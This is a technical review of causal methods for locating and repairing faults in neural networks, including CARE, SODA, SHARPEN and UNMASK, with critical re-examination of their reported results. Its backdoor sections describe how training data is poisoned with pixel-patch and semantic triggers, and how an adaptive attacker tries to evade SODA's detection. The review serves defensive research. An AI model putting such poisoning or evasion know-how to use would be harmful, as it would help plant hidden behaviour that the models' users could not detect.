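Here v is the particle's velocity, p is the best set of weights that this particle has found, and g is the best that any particle has found. The constant ω is 0.8, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41, redrawn at each update. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and its velocity is 0.2, while the particle's best value is 1.3 and the swarm's best is 1.8. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.2, the new velocity is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.41 and the weight moves to 1.41.

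According to the paper, all particles start at the original weights with zero velocity. If that were literally true, they would never move, because w, p and g would be equal and every term in the first rule would be zero. The working code presumably scatters the particles somehow.

"Best" means the lowest value of a fitness function:

fitness = (1 − a) × violation + a × (1 − accuracy)

The engineer sets a between 0 and 1 to control how much accuracy matters. At a = 0.8, losing 1 point of accuracy is worthwhile only if the violation rate falls by more than 4 points. A swarm suits this function because it doesn't need gradients. The function's gradient would be zero almost everywhere, because both terms count answers and a tiny change to one weight usually changes none of them.

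The best value of *a* varied between repairs. In twelve repairs, the researchers chose values ranging from 0.1 to 0.8 after plotting how *a* affected each network's results. An engineer repairing a new network would have to choose *a* the same way.

### A network that predicts incomes

The paper's running example is a network of 139 neurons that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rates at which it predicted high incomes for men and women differed by 1.30 percentage points. The allowed difference was 1 point, which by the paper's own account is probably too strict for real use.

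CARE used about 12,400 sampled inputs and took two minutes to score the hidden neurons. A few stood out, including the eleventh neuron in the third hidden layer and the third neuron in the fifth. CARE kept the 13 highest-scoring neurons and searched with a = 0.8. The search ended in round 17, after ten rounds without improvement. The repair narrowed the gap by 0.6 points, to 0.70, but lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.86, which means about 200 more wrong predictions per 10,000 people.

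### What the repairs achieved

The fairness tests covered six combinations of network and protected feature. Of the other two networks, one assesses credit from German data and the other predicts whether a bank's customers will open a term deposit.

| Network | Protected feature | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
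| Income | Age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Income | Gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit | Age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit | Gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank | Age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The gap shrank by 61.9% on average, with individual reductions ranging from 28% to 99%. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* counts all six as successes, although only three met the 1-point limit. All six ended below 5 points, which the paper treats as a realistic limit.

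For the backdoor tests, the researchers poisoned the training data of three image networks, which recognise traffic signs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. The trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the bottom right corner. In all three networks, it produced the attacker's answer more than 98% of the time before repair and less than 1% of the time afterwards. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points in the digit network, barely changed in the traffic-sign network and rose slightly in the clothing network.

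These figures are less conclusive than they look. CARE did not have access to the real trigger, so it used a reconstruction, a pattern found by searching for one that made the network give the attacker's answer. The researchers then measured success with the same reconstruction, whereas an attacker would use the original. They also searched for new weights using the test images with the reconstructed trigger added, so the reported results come from images for which the weights had already been optimised.

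In these networks, CARE repaired only the dense layers, in which every neuron receives signals from the whole previous layer. It did not change the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges and textures. CARE could therefore mask a defect that arose in the convolutional layers by repairing the dense layers, but could not correct it at its source.

The safety tests used three of the 45 small networks in ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 305 neurons, takes five sensor readings and chooses one of five manoeuvres. Earlier work had shown that each of the three broke a safety rule. For each network, the researchers sampled 10,000 inputs on which it broke the rule, so the violation rate before repair was 100%. After repair, the rates were 0.65%, 0% and 0.01%. Each repaired network also followed the rule on all of another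 10,000 inputs that it had handled correctly before. These results come from samples, so they don't prove that the rule always holds.

All twelve repairs finished in less than ten minutes on a computer with a dual-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. This was possible partly because the networks are very small by current standards. The largest has 107,595 neurons.

### When changing neurons is the wrong remedy

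Besides adjusting a few neurons, engineers can make a network fairer by changing the training data (pre-processing), training the network under fairness constraints (in-processing) or altering its answers afterwards (post-processing). Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, tried nine such methods on four datasets. In 18 of 90 trials, the method made the network less fair. One post-processing method reduced accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset of criminal defendants. Because testing every method takes a lot of resources, Zhang and Sun use causal analysis to choose between the three kinds.

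Their measure resembles CARE's, but they define it more fully. Like Chattopadhyay and colleagues, they force each hidden neuron to evenly spaced values across its observed range, but they average the network's unfairness as the outcome. They do the same for the input features. They count a neuron or feature as responsible if its score is above the network's ordinary unfairness. This threshold has the weakness described above, that a neuron that carries the bias scores low because forcing it blocks the bias.

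The choice then depends on how the responsibility is spread:

- If at most 10% of the input features and at most 10% of the neurons are responsible, use post-processing.
- Otherwise, compare how unevenly the scores vary among the responsible features and among the responsible neurons (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the features vary more, use pre-processing. If not, use in-processing.

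The reasoning is that changing the data should help when a few features stand out, and that the network itself needs changing when a few neurons stand out. In the income network, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 24.9 percentage points. Three features and 33 neurons were responsible. The variation was 0.041 among the features and 0.152 among the neurons, so the rule called for in-processing. The best in-processing method removed almost the entire gap.

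Zhang and Sun scored each kind of method by its gain in group fairness minus its loss of accuracy. By this score, the rule picked the best kind in all ten combinations of dataset and protected feature. The evidence is weak, however, because they designed the rule using these trials and then evaluated it on the same networks. One choice depended on a variation of 0.0018 compared with 0.0020, and the rule never chose post-processing, so the trials did not test the 10% threshold.

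The results for discrimination between matched individuals give a clearer reason to doubt the rule. It picked the best kind of method in eight cases out of ten, and in all eight that was in-processing. Always choosing in-processing would have got the same eight right without any causal analysis.

Their trials also show that improving one kind of fairness can worsen another. Reweighing, a pre-processing method that gives some training examples more weight than others, narrowed the gap between groups in all ten cases but increased discrimination between matched individuals in eight. CARE ranks neurons and searches for repairs using measures of discrimination between individuals, and then checks the gap between groups, so its repairs could also improve one and worsen the other. On the German credit data, Zhang and Sun's network was right 63.3% of the time, while CARE's was right 100% of the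 time before and after repair. Perfect accuracy on such a task probably means that CARE's researchers tested the network on examples it had trained on.

### Searching for several goals at once

With CARE, an engineer has to set the weight given to accuracy, a, before the search begins. In 2024, Liu and colleagues published Counterfactual Causality-Based Repair (CCBR), which removes this requirement. According to Vares and Johnson, CCBR locates faulty neurons by counterfactual tracing and adjusts them with NSGA-III, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives.

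CARE averages over inputs, so it could miss a neuron that causes harm only in a few unusual cases. Counterfactuals concern single cases, so using them to trace individual failures should be better at finding such neurons, but the resulting repair might work only for those failures.

An algorithm of this type keeps a range of candidates instead of a single winner. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three candidate repairs give the following results:

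| Candidate | Gender gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 86% |
| B | 1.0 | 87.5% |
| C | 1.1 | 85% |

A beats C on both counts, so C is ruled out. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so the engineer sees both and can compare them to judge how much to give up for fairness. This still takes judgement, but it no longer depends on guessing a good value of a.

Vares and Johnson report that CCBR improved fairness and security but required heavy computation, sometimes lowered accuracy, and might not work on larger networks.

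Two of the researchers behind CCBR have since changed how they locate faults. In *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still search over several objectives, but score each neuron by its Shapley value, which averages its effect over all the combinations of other neurons that could be active or removed. Neurons that back each other up therefore share the credit. For example, the three detectors that vote on whether a token is present each get a third of the credit for the answer instead of none. The exact calculation covers every subset of neurons, so it has to be approximated by sampling in all but very small networks. Du and colleagues tested the method on four repair tasks against seven specialised methods, and conclude that one framework can repair a wide range of defects.

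### Backdoors with natural triggers

The white square in CARE's tests is an artificial trigger, which a defender may be able to reconstruct because it is small and looks the same in every image. Sun and colleagues address semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural feature. For example, an attacker might label every green car in the training data as a frog, planting a spurious correlation between green cars and frogs without altering the images. Because green cars are rare, the network remains accurate on nearly everything else.

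The SODA method is for someone who has received a trained network from a third party and has a small set of correctly labelled images, equal in size to 5% of the training data. These images may include no green cars. The earlier scoring methods can then fail, because a neuron that detects the trigger may stay at zero on every clean image. Its observed range contains only zero, so forcing it to values within that range changes nothing.

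SODA therefore adds 1 to whatever activation the neuron has, and measures how far the average score for each class c moves:

effect = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x + 1)]|

Unlike CARE's measure, this one compares the network with and without the intervention, and it needs only one forced value per input. SODA applies it to the last dense layer. If the neurons there feed directly into the class scores, adding 1 to a neuron changes each score by exactly the weight that connects them, whatever the input. The causal effect is then the size of that weight, which an engineer could read without running the network.

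To test whether SODA's measure finds the right neurons, Sun and colleagues used 14 attacked networks whose triggers they knew. They defined guilty neurons as those that stood out on triggered images but not on clean ones, and benign neurons as the reverse. The measure picked out 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of the benign ones.

One of their examples, a network that recognises digits on coloured backgrounds, illustrates the rest of the method. The attacker had labelled images of an 8 on a blue background as 3.

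1. **Find the attacker's chosen class.** SODA compares each class's pattern of effects across the neurons with the average pattern of the other classes. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74 for nine of the digits but only 0.45 for 3, which marked it as suspicious.
2. **Find the class under attack.** Clean images of an 8 gave an unusually high score for 3, presumably because the shape of an 8 contributes to the planted rule along with the blue background.
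3. **Reconstruct triggered images.** Starting from clean images of an 8, SODA adjusts the pixels until the network answers 3.
4. **Repair the network.** SODA retrains only the weights on paths through the suspicious neurons, using clean images together with about 100 reconstructed ones that carry their correct label. The loss function adds a penalty for answering 3 on the reconstructed images.

The attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to zero, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.5%. The repair uses ordinary gradients instead of a swarm like CARE's, which is possible because its loss function changes smoothly with the weights.

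Across six datasets, SODA correctly identified the attacked class and the attacker's chosen class in all 14 attacked networks, and raised no false alarms on seven clean ones. Repair reduced the attacks' success rate from 97.2% to zero. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points on average and by 4.9 in the worst case. Sun and colleagues also tried DFR, a method that retrains only a network's last layer to remove spurious correlations. It brought the attack's success rate below 15% in only four of the 14 networks. That may be because few clean images contradict the planted rule, a shortage that SODA makes up for with its reconstructed images.

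The choice of layer affects both how long the analysis takes and whether it succeeds. In a network backdoored using green cars, analysing the last layer revealed the backdoor in 51 seconds, while analysing a layer near the input took almost ten hours and revealed nothing. Sun and colleagues attribute this to early layers capturing low-level features that have less influence on the network's output.

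The researchers also tested an attacker who knows how SODA works and trains the network to make its last-layer activations look alike across inputs. The attacker escaped detection only by reducing the network's accuracy to about 21% or less, which is too low for the network to be useful. All these tests used image classifiers and hand-picked triggers, each linking one class to one other. SODA has not yet been tested on natural triggers that people would find hard to name, or on ones that affect many classes at once.

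## Does causal fault localisation work better than the alternatives?

A repair may succeed because the method chose the right neurons, or because the search for new weights would have succeeded with almost any neurons. A test of causal localisation therefore has to vary only the choice of neurons. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* includes such a test for its method, CARE.

### The same search with different neurons

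The researchers repeated their twelve repairs with three alternatives to CARE's selection of neurons. The first selected the same number of neurons at random, and the second selected that number according to their gradients. The third skipped localisation and searched over every weight in the network, within the time that CARE's search had taken. All other settings were the same as CARE's.

| Neurons selected by | Fairness: gap closed | Fairness: accuracy lost (points) | Backdoors: fall in attack success | Safety: fall in violations |
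|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's causal score | 61.9% | 1.5 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 | 27.4% | 35.7% |
| Chance | 73.7% | 11.8 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| No selection (all weights) | 67.8% | 20.1 | 36.2% | 74.2% |

These averages come from the individual results in the paper's table, because some averages in its text don't match those results. For example, according to the text, gradients removed over 90% of the violations in one aircraft network, but the figure in the table is 14.5%. Most of the mismatches involve that network. The researchers corrected its results after finding a bug, and probably forgot to update the text.

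CARE closed less of the fairness gap between groups than any of the alternatives, but the alternatives lost a lot of accuracy. About 76% of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted a low income for everybody would be 76% accurate and have no gap. The gradient-based repair for race closed 99.5% of the gap and left accuracy at 76%, so the repaired network probably predicted a low income for almost everybody.

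The random selections would have failed CARE's 3-point limit on lost accuracy in all six fairness repairs, and the gradient-based selections would have failed it in five. CARE's own repair for race was borderline, with a loss of 3.2 points.

However, the setup favoured CARE. The researchers had tuned the constant *a*, which sets how much accuracy matters in the search, to CARE's neurons. On the credit network, CARE's accuracy hardly depended on *a*, so they set it to 0.1. At that value, removing 1 point of discrimination outweighs losing almost 9 points of accuracy. They kept 0.1 for that network's gradient-based repairs, which lost 40 and 20 points of accuracy. A higher value might have prevented much of this loss.

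The gradients also measured the wrong quantity for fairness. CARE's score uses the difference between the network's outputs for two matched people, but the gradients were computed for the favourable output itself. The neurons that most influence that output are probably needed for accurate predictions, so changing them was bound to reduce accuracy. The gradient of the difference would have been a better comparison.

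The results for backdoors and safety rules are better evidence for CARE, because there both methods were applied to the same output. A gradient is the effect of a very small intervention, so these results compare large interventions with small ones, and the large ones worked much better. In the traffic-sign network, the attack still worked 96.4% of the time after the gradient-based repair, while CARE's repair stopped it completely. The gradient-based repair came close to CARE's only in one of the three aircraft networks, where it removed 92.5% of the violations.

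Choosing neurons at random worked well for fairness and badly for backdoors, which suggests that localisation matters more for some defects than for others. The fairness gap between groups shrinks whenever a network's outputs become more uniform, so many kinds of damage to the network will reduce it. A backdoor keeps working until something interrupts the path from the trigger to the attacker's chosen output, and a random selection of neurons will often miss that path.

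The search over all weights could in principle have found every repair that CARE found, because it could also change the neurons CARE selected, but it ran out of time first. Localisation therefore helped by making the search smaller, although scoring the neurons took about half of CARE's total running time in the fairness repairs and about a tenth in the safety repairs.

The paper also compares CARE with complete repair methods, which differ from it in more than their choice of neurons. CARE reduced attack success by 99.9%, compared with 19.3% for NNRepair, a method that locates faults from patterns of activation and repairs a single layer. The gap was much smaller for safety rules, where CARE removed 99.6% of the violations and PRDNN removed 97.4%. PRDNN, which calculates new weights by linear programming without causal analysis, also did slightly less damage to other behaviour.

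### Ordinary wrong answers

Many networks need repair just because they are wrong too often, not because they have a backdoor or break a safety rule. You et al. tested 16 repair methods, including CARE, on errors of this kind. They were responding to an interview study in which engineers said they did not trust the published results, partly because each method had its own test conditions. Some developers had repaired a network with part of the data they later tested it on.

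You et al. split the data the same way for every method. Any extra examples a method needed came from a separate repair set. The researchers used a validation set to pick the best repaired network, and used the test set only for the final measurement. They ran each method three times on each of five image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits (MNIST, with an 8-layer network) to photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet, with a 249-layer network).

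Six of the methods change the whole model, usually by retraining it. HUDD, for example, takes the images that a network gets wrong, groups them by what happened inside the network, and retrains the network on more images like them. Two methods repair particular layers, and eight, including CARE, repair particular neurons.

| Level of repair | Errors corrected | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
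|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.2% |
| Neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.0% |
| Layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.5% |

The first column is the repair rate, the share of the original network's errors that the repair corrects. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that the network classified correctly before the repair but incorrectly after it. This rate can look deceptively small beside the repair rate because an accurate network classifies many more images correctly than incorrectly.

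The averages somewhat overstate how well the whole-model methods work, because they leave out some of those methods' failures. Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, You and colleagues excluded 17 because the method did not fit the network, crashed, or reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Five of the 17 involved whole-model methods, all excluded for reducing accuracy. The whole-model methods still have a clear lead. Only 11 of the remaining 63 combinations corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy, and 10 of those used whole-model methods.

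CARE performed poorly, and did worse on the more complex networks. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates and test set sizes.

| Dataset | Layers | Errors before | Repair rate | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8 | 105 | 14.0% | 15 | 30 | 4 minutes |
| UTKFace (faces) | 11 | 191 | 12.4% | 24 | 36 | 11 hours |
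| CIFAR10 (objects) | 42 | 689 | 1.2% | 8 | 18 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR10S (objects, some without colour) | 69 | 3,446 | 0.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 minutes |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 249 | 7,075 | near 0% | almost none | almost none | 65 hours |

On the three smallest networks, CARE introduced more errors than it corrected. On ImageNet, it ran for more than two and a half days and left the network essentially unchanged.

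The study also allows a rough comparison between causal scores and gradients. Arachne, another neuron-level method, uses gradients to find weights that affect wrong answers more than right ones, then searches for better values. You and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between its repair rate and CARE's. Arachne preserved accuracy better, while CARE did less harm to fairness and robustness against attack. Arachne was also much faster on ImageNet, taking under 8 hours. The two methods use different search algorithms, so these results do not isolate the effect of localisation. Still, they give no sign that causal scores find ordinary errors better than gradients.

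You et al. attribute the weakness of neuron-level repair to the way neurons interact. Changing a few neurons can disrupt these interactions and overfit the network to the examples used for repair, whereas retraining adjusts the whole network at once. They do not test this explanation directly. The whole-model methods also tend to use more data, and some are extremely slow. Apricot, which trains 20 further networks on parts of the training data to learn how to adjust the original, took 227 hours on CIFAR10.

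CARE's defenders could reasonably reply that it was built for defects that someone can define and measure, such as a backdoor, and that You et al. deliberately excluded such defects from their study. A backdoor can be the single cause of thousands of wrong answers, whereas the 105 digits that the MNIST network misclassified may have had dozens of unrelated causes. In that case, there was no small group of neurons responsible for the errors.

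Reliance on a spurious feature falls between these cases. It resembles a backdoor when an engineer can define it as a change in the answer after erasing the hospital's token from a scan. But in the real X-rays, most regions of the image contained clues to the hospital, so the network may have used many cues through many neurons. Localisation is more likely to help when the network relies on a single token than when it relies on a hospital's whole style of image.

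Whichever method engineers choose, they can limit the harm by keeping the original network and combining its answers with those of the repaired one. You et al. tried several ways of doing this, such as averaging the two networks' confidence in each answer. In the example they report in detail, this reduced the number of correct answers that the repair turned wrong, as well as the harm to fairness and robustness, and accuracy stayed fairly high. Combining the networks doesn't remove the cause of the side effects, and the simplest version doubles the computation for every answer.

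### Backdoors in a larger network

The defence of CARE is weaker for large networks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, planted three kinds of backdoor in each of three image networks and ran CARE on them. The triggers were a patch of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. In VGG13, which classified small images, CARE reduced attack success by about 98% for every trigger. In VGG16, which processed images of 224 by 224 pixels, it reduced attack success by less than 2% and took about 11 hours, more than nine of which were spent scoring neurons.

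CARE was designed for defects like backdoors, so the type of defect cannot explain this failure. However, a rival method's developers ran the test and may not have tuned CARE as carefully as its own developers would have.

The SHARPEN method replaces CARE's interventions, which require rerunning the network many times for each neuron, with approximate Shapley values. It computes these with Deep SHAP, an algorithm that compares a network's activations on one input with reference activations from ordinary inputs, then passes the credit for the difference backwards through the layers. A single backward pass gives a value for every neuron and takes about as much computation as a gradient. Unlike a gradient, each value reflects a change of realistic size, but Deep SHAP introduces an approximation at each nonlinear function in the network.

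For a backdoor, localisation and repair go as follows:

1. Feed an image with the trigger to the attacked network and to a clean version of it, and calculate the Shapley values in both.
2. Score each layer by the average difference between the two networks, |S_faulty − S_clean|, and keep the layers with the highest scores.
3. Score the neurons in those layers by the same difference and keep the top *K*.
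4. In convolutional layers, trace each high-scoring activation to the filter that produced it, then to the weights in that filter that contributed most.
5. Search for changes to these weights that stop the attack, preserve accuracy, bring the activations back towards normal and stay small.

In one VGG16 network, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores. The search in step 5 uses CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes that distribution around the best ones. This lets it learn which weights should change together, which CARE's swarm does not do explicitly. In a test on VGG13, selecting 20 neurons gave the best repair. Smaller selections missed important neurons, and larger ones made the search harder.

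Sun and colleagues score a repair by adding the percentage fall in attack success to the percentage change in accuracy. The score is 100 if the repair stops every attack and leaves accuracy unchanged, and higher if accuracy also rises. The table gives averages over the three triggers and includes I-Repair, which finds influential weights by their gradients and adjusts them by gradient descent.

| Network | SHARPEN | CARE | I-Repair | SHARPEN's time | CARE's time |
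|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 97.8 | 92.2 | 81.3 | 32 seconds | 8 minutes |
| ResNet18 | 104.6 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 28 seconds | 10 minutes |
| VGG16 | 86.6 | −1.4 | 47.3 | 3 minutes | 11 hours |

SHARPEN also did better than CARE against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an image slightly to change the network's answer. SHARPEN averaged 96.9 on two networks, and CARE averaged 91.1. CARE came second of the seven methods, ahead of I-Repair at 81.9, so causal localisation remains competitive with much newer methods on smaller networks with a well-defined defect.

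The need for a clean network in step 1 is a serious limitation. The researchers had one in the experiments because they trained each network normally before poisoning it. An engineer with a clean version could use it instead of repairing the attacked one. That might even be better, since an unattacked ResNet18 on the same traffic-sign data was 98.98% accurate, while the repaired ones reached at most about 94%. SHARPEN's general description requires only a contrast between inputs that show the defect and inputs that don't, but its published algorithm and backdoor example both compare two networks.

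These scores don't prove that Shapley values find better neurons than CARE does, either, because SHARPEN also uses a different search algorithm and objective. Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of localisation in a smaller experiment by running SHARPEN's search on the highest-ranked neurons, on random ones and on the lowest-ranked ones.

| Defect | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
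| Backdoor (fall in attack success) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial attack (fall in attack success) | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness in income predictions (fall) | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

Much as in CARE's experiment, repairing random neurons is useless against backdoors but does reduce unfairness. This time, though, the random fairness repair lost only 1.5% of accuracy and reduced unfairness far less than the guided repair. Much of the apparent success of random neurons in CARE's fairness tests therefore probably came from the loss of accuracy. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments measure unfairness differently.

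Together, the two experiments are good evidence that localisation helps with defects that can be defined, but much weaker evidence about which kind of localisation is best. Comparing the kinds would require running the same search algorithm on CARE's neurons, SHARPEN's neurons and a well-chosen gradient-based set, tuning it separately for each set, and including some large networks.

### Finding neurons by association

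*Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents INNER, a method that estimates each neuron's contribution to a defect with model probes, an interpretability technique that typically tests what can be read from a network's activations. The paper reports that other repair methods also improved when given the neurons INNER found. This is the right sort of experiment because it changes which neurons are repaired while keeping the repair method the same.

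Probes of this kind provide evidence only of association. Yet in tests by You and colleagues, INNER's repair rate was significantly higher than CARE's, and it took about 2 hours on ImageNet, compared with 65 for CARE. It also broke more correct answers. On MNIST, it corrected about 23 of the 105 errors but broke about 88 correct answers, nearly three times as many as CARE did. INNER optimises the neurons it finds by training, and You and colleagues found that methods that use training generally correct more errors than those that use search, but also break more correct answers. INNER's higher repair rate may therefore have little to do with how it finds neurons.

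INNER's results against backdoors are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues give it an average score of 94.0 on ResNet18, the closest any method came to SHARPEN there, and use that score to claim that SHARPEN beats its best rival by 10.56. But the average includes a 19.86% rise in accuracy for a network that started at 86.89%, which would put it above 100%. The 19.86% figure must be a mistake, so the margin is unreliable.

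*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) looks for associations first and then checks them by intervention. It records which neurons are active, and how strongly, when a network processes ordinary inputs and inputs altered by an attacker. It represents each run as a graph and trains a second network, which tells the two kinds of graph apart with 99% accuracy. The candidates for repair are the neurons and connections that most help the second network do this, along with neurons that are active only under attack.

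Some of these neurons may only react to the attack, so DeepProv tests each one by switching it off, or by moving its activation part of the way towards its usual value on ordinary inputs, and measuring accuracy on both attacked and ordinary inputs. It keeps a change only if accuracy rises more under attack than it falls on ordinary inputs, then tests the changes it kept in combination.

The system repairs the network by applying the interventions every time the network runs, without changing the weights. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that intervening on a single layer raised accuracy under attack by 55% on average, across networks that classify images or detect malware. In some cases, switching off one neuron improved robustness by 20%.

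## How is a failure traced to features of the input or the training data?

After finding the neurons behind a wrong answer, an engineer still has to find out what in the scan or sentence activated them. This requires intervening on the input or working out which part of the process that produced the data has changed.

### The smallest change that removes a failure

Intervening on inputs is an established way to debug ordinary software. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) starts from one failing test, which consists of an input and a check on the program's result. The paper's tool, Holmes, makes many small changes to the input and runs the program on each version with the same check. It then shows the developer up to three passing inputs that differ least from the failing one. The method can also compare the steps the program executes on the passing and failing inputs.

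In one example, a real bug made a Java library that turns text into numbers fail on the hexadecimal number 0Xfade. The error message pointed to a block of code that had no case for the final letter e, but adding one did not help. Holmes found that 0xfade, which differs only in its lowercase x, passed. The cause was a condition that did not allow for a capital X in the prefix.

The comparison works because both spellings mean the same number, so the program should treat them alike. Johnson and colleagues assume that small changes generally leave the correct result unchanged, but they acknowledge exceptions.

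The evidence that Holmes helps developers is modest. In a study with 37 developers, participants identified the cause of a bug in 86% of attempts with Holmes and 80% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). They also took longer with Holmes on five of the six bugs. The paper says that causal testing applies to 71% of real bugs, but that figure excludes 191 of the 330 bugs examined because the researchers could not judge them. They found that the method would be useful for 76 bugs, 47 of which would need heavy computation.

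### From programs to networks

McQueary, Mim and colleagues (2024), in *Py-holmes*, adapt the idea to neural networks. Random edits to a few pixels will rarely correct a wrong answer, so Py-holmes uses the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x:

x ← x − η · ∂L/∂x

Each step changes the input in the direction that most reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on a user-set rate η. Repeating the step produces a series of inputs, each further from the original than the last and usually with a lower loss. An attacker can make a network fail by using the same formula with a plus sign, so McQueary and colleagues call their altered inputs "assistive".

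Py-holmes then compares each new input's activations in the network's final embedding layer, which holds the network's last internal description of the input, with those of the original input. It reports the three passing and three failing inputs whose activations are most similar to the original's. This comparison replaces Holmes's comparison of executed steps, because a network executes much the same steps for every input.

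In the paper's demonstration, a network misreads an obvious handwritten 5. The user plots how each pixel changed between the original and the passing versions, and concludes that the network relies too much on 5s that cross certain areas of the image. McQueary and colleagues suggest drawing new 5s that avoid those areas and adding them to the training data. They had not yet tested whether this helps.

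The evaluation was informal and used only MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels. Vares and Johnson list the restriction to MNIST as one of the tool's main limitations. The paper gives no success rates, and its user study was still being planned.

It can also be hard to identify a cause from the difference between a passing and a failing input. Johnson and colleagues argue that the two inputs should ideally differ in one factor, as 0Xfade and 0xfade do. But a gradient step can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image at once, and the user must then decide which changes matter and what they have in common.

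Gradients can also fail to reveal the cause, as in the small token-reading network, where the token's gradient is zero on every scan. Py-holmes would not change a misread scan from that network, however many steps it took. This is an extreme case, because gradients in real networks are seldom exactly zero.

### Is an altered image a counterfactual?

McQueary and colleagues point out that anyone can check the causal model's result by running the altered input through the network.

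In a causal model of the world, Pearl's counterfactuals change one variable and keep the background conditions of the case fixed. The scan would be otherwise identical without the technician's token. If the patient didn't have pneumonia, the lung shadow would probably be gone but the token would still be there. Both counterfactuals change a meaningful part of the image.

A gradient step on the pixels is not constrained by the process that produced them. It may slightly fade a token, brighten part of a rib and add a faint speckle that no X-ray machine would produce. McQueary and colleagues call their altered inputs unnatural and advise against training on them.

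To show that a network's response is a mistake, a tester needs a change to the input that a person can name and that is known not to affect the correct answer.

### Testing named patterns in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to make such changes automatically for networks that classify text. Their main test is natural language inference, in which the network decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with well-documented shortcuts, on the standard dataset MNLI.

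UNMASK finds and tests shortcuts as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "not" or "never". A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
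2. **Test for correlation.** The program runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples and keeps those that are associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a part held back for confirmation.
3. **Screen the network.** It looks at examples that have the pattern but not the associated label. A network that relies on the pattern should wrongly choose that label unusually often.
4. **Edit the text.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python test confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be.
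5. **Measure the effect.** A pattern counts as a cause if removing it lowers the network's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Ten remained after statistical tests and removing duplicates, and all ten passed the screening. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

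| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
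| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a network does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data, but the last row, which they take as evidence, is better described as inconclusive. The fall of 7.4 points is larger than the falls for two of the patterns they confirmed. The pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of texts, and they calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

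The edits improve on gradient steps because they are meant to keep the correct label. If they do, a large change in the output is evidence of a mistake as well as of reliance. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 from the inference task. The other five inference edits had drifted towards neutral, for instance when "never" became "rarely". A network should lower its probability for the old label after such a drift, so in the extreme case these five edits alone could produce a fall of 10 points. The real distortion is probably much smaller because all five were borderline, but several of the measured effects are also below 10 points.

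The edits also remove every listed pattern in an example at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. Rewriting may change other things, such as a sentence's formality. Paraphrases that keep the pattern would be a useful control.

Film reviews provided a check for false positives. The strongest patterns there were words such as "superb" and "stupid", which express the opinion the network is supposed to detect. UNMASK tested 13 of these patterns on two datasets and confirmed none. BERT's answers barely changed when the edits expressed the same opinion in other words.

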